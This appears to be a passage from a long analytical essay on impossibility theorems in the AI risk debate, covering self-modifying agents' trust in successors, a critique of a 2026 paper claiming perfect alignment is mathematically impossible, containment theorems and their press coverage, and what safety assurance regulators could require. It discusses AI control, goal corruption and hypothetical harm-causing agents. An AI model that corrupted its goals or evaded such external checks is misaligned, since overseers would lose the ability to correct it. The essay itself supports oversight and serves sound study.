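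Demski and colleagues study updateless agents, which choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning anything. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its responses to all possible situations at once and its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. This is because a modification could only produce behaviour that the agent could have chosen anyway. But such an agent works out all its decisions in advance, which the Vingean principle was meant to avoid.

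They also prove a theorem about an agent that makes one decision at a time and knows only that its later decisions will follow the same rule. This is closer to the original problem, but the theorem needs much stronger assumptions. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also expect its later choice to be at least as good as its estimate of the best available result, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent won't fail to coordinate with its own later choices. Without that assumption, if an agent gets $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice and nothing for mixing them, it may press red each time because it expects to press red the other time.

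They call their results mathematical sketches and would like to extend them to agents that are uncertain about mathematics, starting from logical induction. One problem is that a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, so the commitments an agent would have made at the start may be foolish. They suggest several extra conditions on the probabilities and conjecture that some version of these would be enough for a more realistic theorem.

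### Trust based on evidence

Löb's theorem shows that an agent can't justify trust in itself by proving, in its own system, that whatever the system proves is true. Mathematicians have other grounds for trusting themselves. A mathematician who leaves a problem for next year has no proof that her reasoning will be correct then, but she may know that colleagues have checked her past work and found few errors, which is a good reason to expect few errors in her future work. An AI could similarly rely on its record, on tests of its successor and on checks by other systems. Language models, in any case, don't choose their actions by searching for formal proofs.

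An agent can also prove that a successor is safe without assuming that the successor's proofs are right. For example, if the successor can only choose among ten valve settings, and the agent has proved that each is safe, it doesn't matter how the successor chooses. The people who build an AI may have their own reasons to believe that F is sound, and they can install the successor themselves.

Those who consider the obstacle important can reply that a track record is too weak for an AI that modifies itself very often. If each of a million modifications has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. To keep the total risk over a billion modifications to 1 per cent, the risk of each would have to be about one in 100 billion. Establishing so low a rate by testing would require about 300 billion trials without a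 failure. A corrupted AI might also not try to repair itself, and a record that weaker versions built up on easier problems may be a poor guide to a stronger version. Formal proof is the best-known way to reach such confidence in a piece of reasoning. But requiring a safety proof for every modification does not avoid the obstacle, because that is the rule the parent started with.

They can add that the obstacle appears even in an idealized setting, where the parent knows its successor's code, shares its goals and has unlimited time. If we can't explain why this agent should trust its successor, we may not understand self-trust well enough to rely on it in more realistic settings. Garrabrant and colleagues have a similar reason for studying impractical algorithms. They expect reliable systems to be easier to design if engineers can relate them to an ideal method that is known to work.

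This is a good argument for the research, but the numbers are also a reason not to rely on proof. A proof that a successor is safe depends on assumptions about the hardware, the goal and the outside world, and nobody can show that these are wrong less than once in 100 billion cases. An agent that could prove its own logic sound would still face the risk that they are wrong. An agent could reduce that risk without such a proof by modifying itself less often, keeping older versions that people can restore, and leaving some checks outside its own control.

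## Assessing published claims in the AI risk debate

In April 2026, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues published *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* in the journal *PNAS Nexus*. They say they have proved that nobody can fully align advanced AI, that is, make it act entirely in accordance with human values and interests. They write that perfect alignment of AI agents is "mathematically unattainable", particularly if the models behind them become general enough. They recommend accepting some misalignment and building many agents with different goals, which would keep one another in check.

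### The proof and its conclusion

The proof appears in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues model an agent as a process that responds to inputs while training or adaptation changes its internal state. The agent *converges* if its output for every input eventually settles. Their main argument goes as follows:

- Z1. An AI with general intelligence must be able to carry out any computation.
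- Z2. For any Turing machine M and input x, someone could build an agent that simulates M on x, keeps changing its outputs while the simulation runs, and gives constant outputs once M stops. This agent converges if and only if M stops on x.
- Z3. No program can therefore tell, for every agent, whether it converges.
- Z4. The behaviour of AI agents is therefore unpredictable and uncontrollable, and steering it is "equally impossible".
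- Z5. Perfect alignment is therefore impossible, and misalignment is inevitable.

Z3 follows from Z2 by the halting theorem, but convergence and alignment are different properties. For example, a chatbot that answers every question with the same insult converges, while one that keeps finding better explanations may never do so. We can repair the argument by using an agent that harms people only if M stops, like HaltHarm in the containment argument. This proves that no program can tell, for every agent, whether it is aligned. ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* calls the 2026 proof the sharpest statement of the argument so far, but Alfonseca and colleagues had already proved a theorem about harm itself in 2016.

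Even the repaired theorem does not imply Z5. If no agent were aligned, a checker that always answered "misaligned" would be right about every agent, so whether an agent is aligned would be decidable. A proof that this is undecidable therefore implies that some possible agents are aligned.

Z4 also treats prediction and control as the same thing. An operator who switches an agent off after an hour controls how long it runs without predicting whether it would ever have stopped by itself.

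Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also argue from Gödel's theorem that an AI that can carry out any computation works within a formal system and encounters true statements that the system cannot prove. It then has to rely on rules of thumb or outside data, which leads to unpredictable results. They say any system of constraints that people add is incomplete too, so no finite hierarchy of controls makes the AI fully predictable.

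### The four checks

The first check is whether the proof covers every agent the claim covers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues extend their result from the agent they constructed to every agent based on a large language model ("any LLM AI agent"), but the proof shows only that no single program is right about all agents. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) applies Rice's theorem to properties such as being an "intelligent moral machine", and includes a warning that the theorem doesn't make every particular case undecidable. Z1 doesn't extend the proof to every such agent either, because an agent that can run any program may still have a fixed filter on everything it does.

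The second check is about consistency and accuracy. Gödel's theorem applies to consistent formal systems, but language models contradict themselves, and nobody has identified a consistent system whose theorems are a model's outputs. An incomplete system can also be predictable. Suppose a program prints the theorems of Peano arithmetic in a fixed order. Peano arithmetic is incomplete, but anyone with a copy of the program can work out what it will print next. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues contrast systems like Peano arithmetic with Presburger arithmetic, the complete theory of addition, and describe systems limited to Presburger arithmetic as predictable. But a system with that limit can still be dangerous, since a railway controller that can only add may send two trains onto the same track.

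The halting argument, for its part, rules out only a checker that always answers and never errs.

On the third check, the agent in Z2 needs unlimited memory, because M may use any amount. A real agent has finite memory, so whether its outputs settle is decidable in principle, though exhaustive checking would take impractically long. Convergence also depends on the agent's entire infinite future. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their ideas in debates of at most 50 comments, and anyone could read a debate to see whether the models had come to agree.

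Finally, an agent meant to defeat a particular checker has to learn the checker's verdict on it before acting. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues give no reason to expect real agents to have this access. They do argue that a central controller would be one more uncontrollable agent, but a controller can be a short, fixed program on a separate computer, with none of the general abilities of the agents it restricts.

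The strongest conclusion that survives is this:

If some agents meet a precise definition of aligned behaviour and others don't, no program can tell for every possible agent with unlimited time and memory whether that agent meets the definition.

This would be a good reason to distrust a company that sold a perfect test for all AI systems, but it is no reason to think that any particular system is misaligned. Hector Zenil, the paper's senior author, was more cautious in an interview with PsyPost, a psychology news site. He said that the result "does not mean AI safety is hopeless" and that perfect, permanent alignment is too strong an ideal (Dolan 2026, *Fascinating new research suggests artificial neurodivergence could help*). But he also said that some misalignment is unavoidable in sufficiently general systems, which the theorem doesn't imply.

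### Ten debates between language models

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also ran an experiment in which language models debated ten ethical questions, such as whether people should have a right to assisted dying and whether governments should restrict free speech to combat misinformation. They used one group of mainly commercial models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and another of open models, which anyone can download. The commercial group included Meta's LLaMA, although Meta lets people download it.

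Each group also had "red agents" to disrupt any emerging agreement. A human expert did this in the commercial group. In the open group, the researchers prompted two language models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, to be contrary. The participants took turns, and each model's memory held the last ten comments. A debate ended after 50 comments, after 45 minutes, or when three comments in a row were repetitive. The researchers analyzed 1,029 comments in all.

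The paper's main measure, the Opinion Stability Index, combines changes in a comment's meaning (40 per cent), emotional tone (30 per cent) and complexity (30 per cent). The paper counted a change of opinion when the index fell below a threshold. It attributed the change to a red agent if the comment was close enough in time and meaning to one of the red agent's comments, or if the model's changes correlated with earlier changes in what the red agent wrote.

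| | Commercial group | Open group |
|---|---|---|
| Red agents | one human expert | two language models |
| Clusters of comments with similar meanings | at most 5 | more than 12 |
| Changes of opinion | few | many |
| Most easily influenced model | LLaMA | openchat |

The models in both groups mostly stayed polite. The preprint *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) reports 123 more agreements than disagreements in the commercial group and 90 more in the open group.

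Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that open models are more diverse and easier to steer, and that this makes a group of them more resilient. But the groups differed in their red agents as well as their models, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that having two red agents instead of one probably contributed. It is also unclear exactly which open models took part, because the supplement's list omits openchat and Mistral-OpenOrca.

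The measures have problems too. To calculate complexity, the researchers converted each comment into a string of bits and split it into four-bit blocks, of which only 16 are possible. The score adds a fixed amount for each type of block that appears, plus the logarithm of how often it appears. Repeating a comment word for word would double every count and raise the score by up to 16 bits, although the argument would be the same. The threshold for influence is also easy to meet. In a 50-comment debate, a comment that directly follows a red agent's gets about 0.8 out of 1 for closeness in time. It then needs only a little over 0.4 for similarity of meaning to count as influenced, and two comments on the same question might well be that similar without any influence.

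A more basic limitation is that variety of opinion doesn't measure safety. The researchers didn't test whether a diverse group would stop one of its members from carrying out a harmful plan. ScienceBlog also noted that nobody has tested the idea on AI systems that control infrastructure or make medical decisions. Zenil told Dolan that the experiment was a proof of principle.

### Whether diverse agents need the theorem

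The case for diverse agents doesn't depend on the impossibility theorem. A hospital may ask a second doctor to check a diagnosis without believing that a perfect doctor is mathematically impossible. If anything, the theorem counts against the proposal under the paper's interpretation, in which undecidability makes an agent uncontrollable. A single program can run all the agents in turn, so the group is also a program and the theorem applies to it too. Under that interpretation, the group would be as uncontrollable as a single agent.

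The proposal depends on agents failing for different reasons. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that the probability of all the agents turning harmful falls exponentially with their number, as long as their objectives are unrelated. If each of five agents independently has a 10 per cent chance of turning harmful, the probability that all five do is 1 in 100,000, but the probability that at least one does is about 41 per cent. The group is therefore safer than a single agent only if the other members can usually stop a harmful one.

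The chances may not be independent either. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the agents share a flaw that makes all of them harmful, adding more of the same agents can't reduce the risk below 1 per cent. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues themselves suggest that the commercial models gave similar answers because their training data contained the same biases.

### Impossibility theorems as grounds for alarm

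Alfonseca and colleagues published their containment theorem in January 2021. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, said that controlling a superintelligent AI "would be fundamentally impossible". The body of the release describes the result more accurately, saying that no algorithm can always determine whether an AI would harm people. But it omits the paper's caveat that we use billions of programs every day without formal guarantees. IO+ ran the headline *‘Superintelligent machines are uncontrollable’*, which doesn't limit the claim to control by humans.

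Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, warned in the release that if a containment program produced no output, people wouldn't know whether it was still analyzing the threat or had already stopped the AI. This is a problem only if the AI can act while the program is running. The operators could keep the AI switched off until the program reports that it is safe, and abandon the analysis after a fixed time.

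Coverage of the 2026 paper contained the same kind of exaggeration. ScienceBlog wrote that, if Zenil and his colleagues are right, AI safety research that assumes alignment is achievable in principle "is working toward a target that doesn't exist". King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) was somewhat more careful, saying that "perfect guaranteed alignment" is impossible. The word "guaranteed" matters because an AI may be aligned even if nobody can prove it.

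On 4 October 2026 a Ukrainian news site published a report in Russian, *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"). It attributes this to a study in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, but gives no authors, title or date. The report's main theorem is Rice's, which it dates to 1953. Rice published the theorem in the *Transactions* that year, in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. The study is therefore very probably Rice's paper, which is about computable functions and doesn't discuss AI.

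The news report also uses the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It says that trying every route would take 77 years for 20 cities and 8.4 quadrillion years for 30, and that faster processors can't solve the problem. But a method from 1962 avoids trying every route by building up the best route from the best routes through smaller sets of cities. It needs about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities. At a billion steps a second, it takes less than a second for 20 cities and about 16 minutes for 30. The problem does become hard as n grows, but the report's figures are for a needlessly slow method.

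Yampolskiy argues that people shouldn't build superintelligence unless someone can show that humans could control it. He wrote in 2021 that no one had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that such control is possible in principle, and that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before investing in it. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* also includes an objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind, so one counterexample would refute it.

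Yampolskiy is entitled to put the burden of proof on the people who create the risk. That is a judgement about responsibility, and it would be just as reasonable if the halting problem were solvable. But his rule about unsolvable problems doesn't fit software verification, which is unsolvable in general, because the engineers who verified the seL4 kernel were right to go ahead.

Remmelt Ellen, in *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, presents a more ambitious argument that draws on the work of the philosopher Forrest Landry. It has four main steps:

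- A self-sufficient AI has to repair and replace its own hardware and code, so its parts change over time.
- Parts that happen to create the conditions they need will tend to persist and multiply.
- Hardware can tolerate, and needs, very different conditions from human bodies.
- The AI can't detect and correct all the effects of its parts, so the Earth gradually becomes uninhabitable for people.

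Ellen concludes that the AI would "necessarily" cause human extinction, while stating that the post contains no formal reasoning. Landry estimates that extinction would take less than 500 years.

Landry has used Rice's theorem to argue that people can't make AI safe. According to a machine-written interview summary on TubeGraph, he takes the theorem to mean that one algorithm cannot evaluate another. If the summary is accurate, he is mistaken. The programs that settled the five-state busy beaver problem evaluated millions of other programs and were right about every one they decided.

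Rice's theorem doesn't support the fourth step either. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees even though it can't track the room's molecules. Ellen recognizes that every method of control is incomplete and that the question is whether more control is possible than is necessary. Rice's theorem doesn't determine either amount. One commenter replied to the post that an aligned AI would foresee this kind of selection and design against it. Ellen answered that correcting errors at one level of a system doesn't tell the AI how to recognize errors at higher levels. Resolving this central disagreement would take evidence about how well complex systems can correct themselves.

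### Impossibility theorems as grounds for reassurance

Other writers use the same mathematics to argue that machines will never rival people. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose maintained that genuine intelligence requires understanding, that understanding requires awareness, and that no computation can produce either. One of his examples was a chess position in which White has far fewer pieces than Black but can draw by moving the king back and forth behind an unbroken wall of pawns. The chess computer Deep Thought instead captured a rook with one of the pawns, which opened the wall and lost the game. Penrose took this as a sign that the computer could calculate but didn't understand what a wall of pawns was.

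In *Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle* (2012), the logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord argued against the singularity, a hypothetical process in which AI systems design ever more intelligent successors. He relied on the fact that machines limited to what Turing machines can compute can't build machines that exceed this limit. He believes that human minds exceed it, and in 2006 he and several colleagues argued for this using the busy beaver problem. They assumed that once people have found the value for n states, they will eventually find the value for n + 1. People could then find the value for any number of states, which no program can do.

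The record so far gives little support to that assumption. Finding the fifth value took decades and a great deal of computing, and the sixth depends on a question that seems beyond known mathematics. The argument about the singularity has a different weakness. A beginner's chess program and a world-beating one are both limited to what Turing machines can compute, and so are an AI system that does research slowly and one that does it a thousand times faster. AI systems could therefore design much more capable successors without crossing Bringsjord's limit.

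In 2026 AI systems solved several open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao commented in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture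 for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

These results refute the prediction that computers can't do original mathematics. They also weaken Feferman's contrast between mathematicians who rely on insight and machines that search mechanically through derivations, since these systems didn't find their results by listing every possible proof. Anyone who still thinks such work requires understanding should conclude that the systems have some. If "understanding" means conscious awareness, as it did for Penrose, the proofs alone can't show whether the systems have it.

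The results don't refute the thesis that the mind surpasses every machine, because Lucas and Penrose never denied that a machine could produce any particular theorem. Their arguments fail because of what they assume about human consistency and self-knowledge, and would fail even if no computer had ever proved anything new. The results don't weaken the halting theorem either. Even if an AI one day settles whether Antihydra stops, no AI will settle every question of that kind.

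Penrose's thesis would give little reassurance about safety even if it were true. An AI that finds a flaw in a bank's software can do a lot of damage, whether or not it understands what a bank is.

### What assurance to require

People who are alarmed about AI have a better case if they start from what the theorems rule out, such as the perfect checker in Gumbau Mezquita's trilemma. If a government wants one general-purpose checker for every AI that companies might submit, with no risk of approving a harmful one, it must either accept that the checker will fail to approve some harmless systems or restrict by law which systems companies may build.

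The drawbacks depend on what happens when the checker returns "don't know". Suppose companies submit 1,000 systems, 10 of them harmful, and a sound checker approves 600 and leaves 400 undecided.

| Rule for undecided systems | Harmful systems in use | Harmless systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| allow them | 10 | 0 |
| block them | 0 | 390 |

People who fear that a single harmful system could cause a catastrophe will prefer the second rule, while those who expect nothing worse than a faulty product may prefer the first. Computability theory doesn't determine who is right.

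Nobody can yet give a formal proof that a large language model will never harm people, mainly because trained networks are hard to analyze and harm is hard to define. Requiring such a proof before deployment would therefore stop deployment for now. This may be the right policy for a system that could do irreversible damage. But requiring no risk at all would rule out deployment permanently, because any proof depends on assumptions about the world that could be false.

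Regulators usually require less than certainty. In aviation, for example, they expect manufacturers of large airliners to show that a system will fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours, on average. A similar rule for AI would have to specify which harms count, how unlikely they must be, what evidence is acceptable and who must provide it. Haider, who considers AI containment provably impossible, recommends putting resources into risk management and adaptive oversight. That recommendation is reasonable without the premise, since we manage the risks of many technologies that nobody has proved uncontainable.

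### Three claims rewritten

The table gives accurate versions of three claims. The third uses the theorem by Reinhardt about what an idealized mathematician can know.

| Overstated claim | Accurate version |
|---|---|
| Max Planck Society: it is fundamentally impossible to control a superintelligent AI. | No program can block every AI that would harm people and also allow every AI that wouldn't. |
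| The October 2026 news report: nobody can prove mathematically that an AI will always behave safely. | Every sound method of proof will fail to prove the safety of some safe programs, but it may succeed for the program someone wants to use. |
| Penrose: Gödel's theorem shows that no computer can match human mathematical understanding. | If everything an idealized mathematician can know is the output of some program, she can't know with certainty which program it is. |
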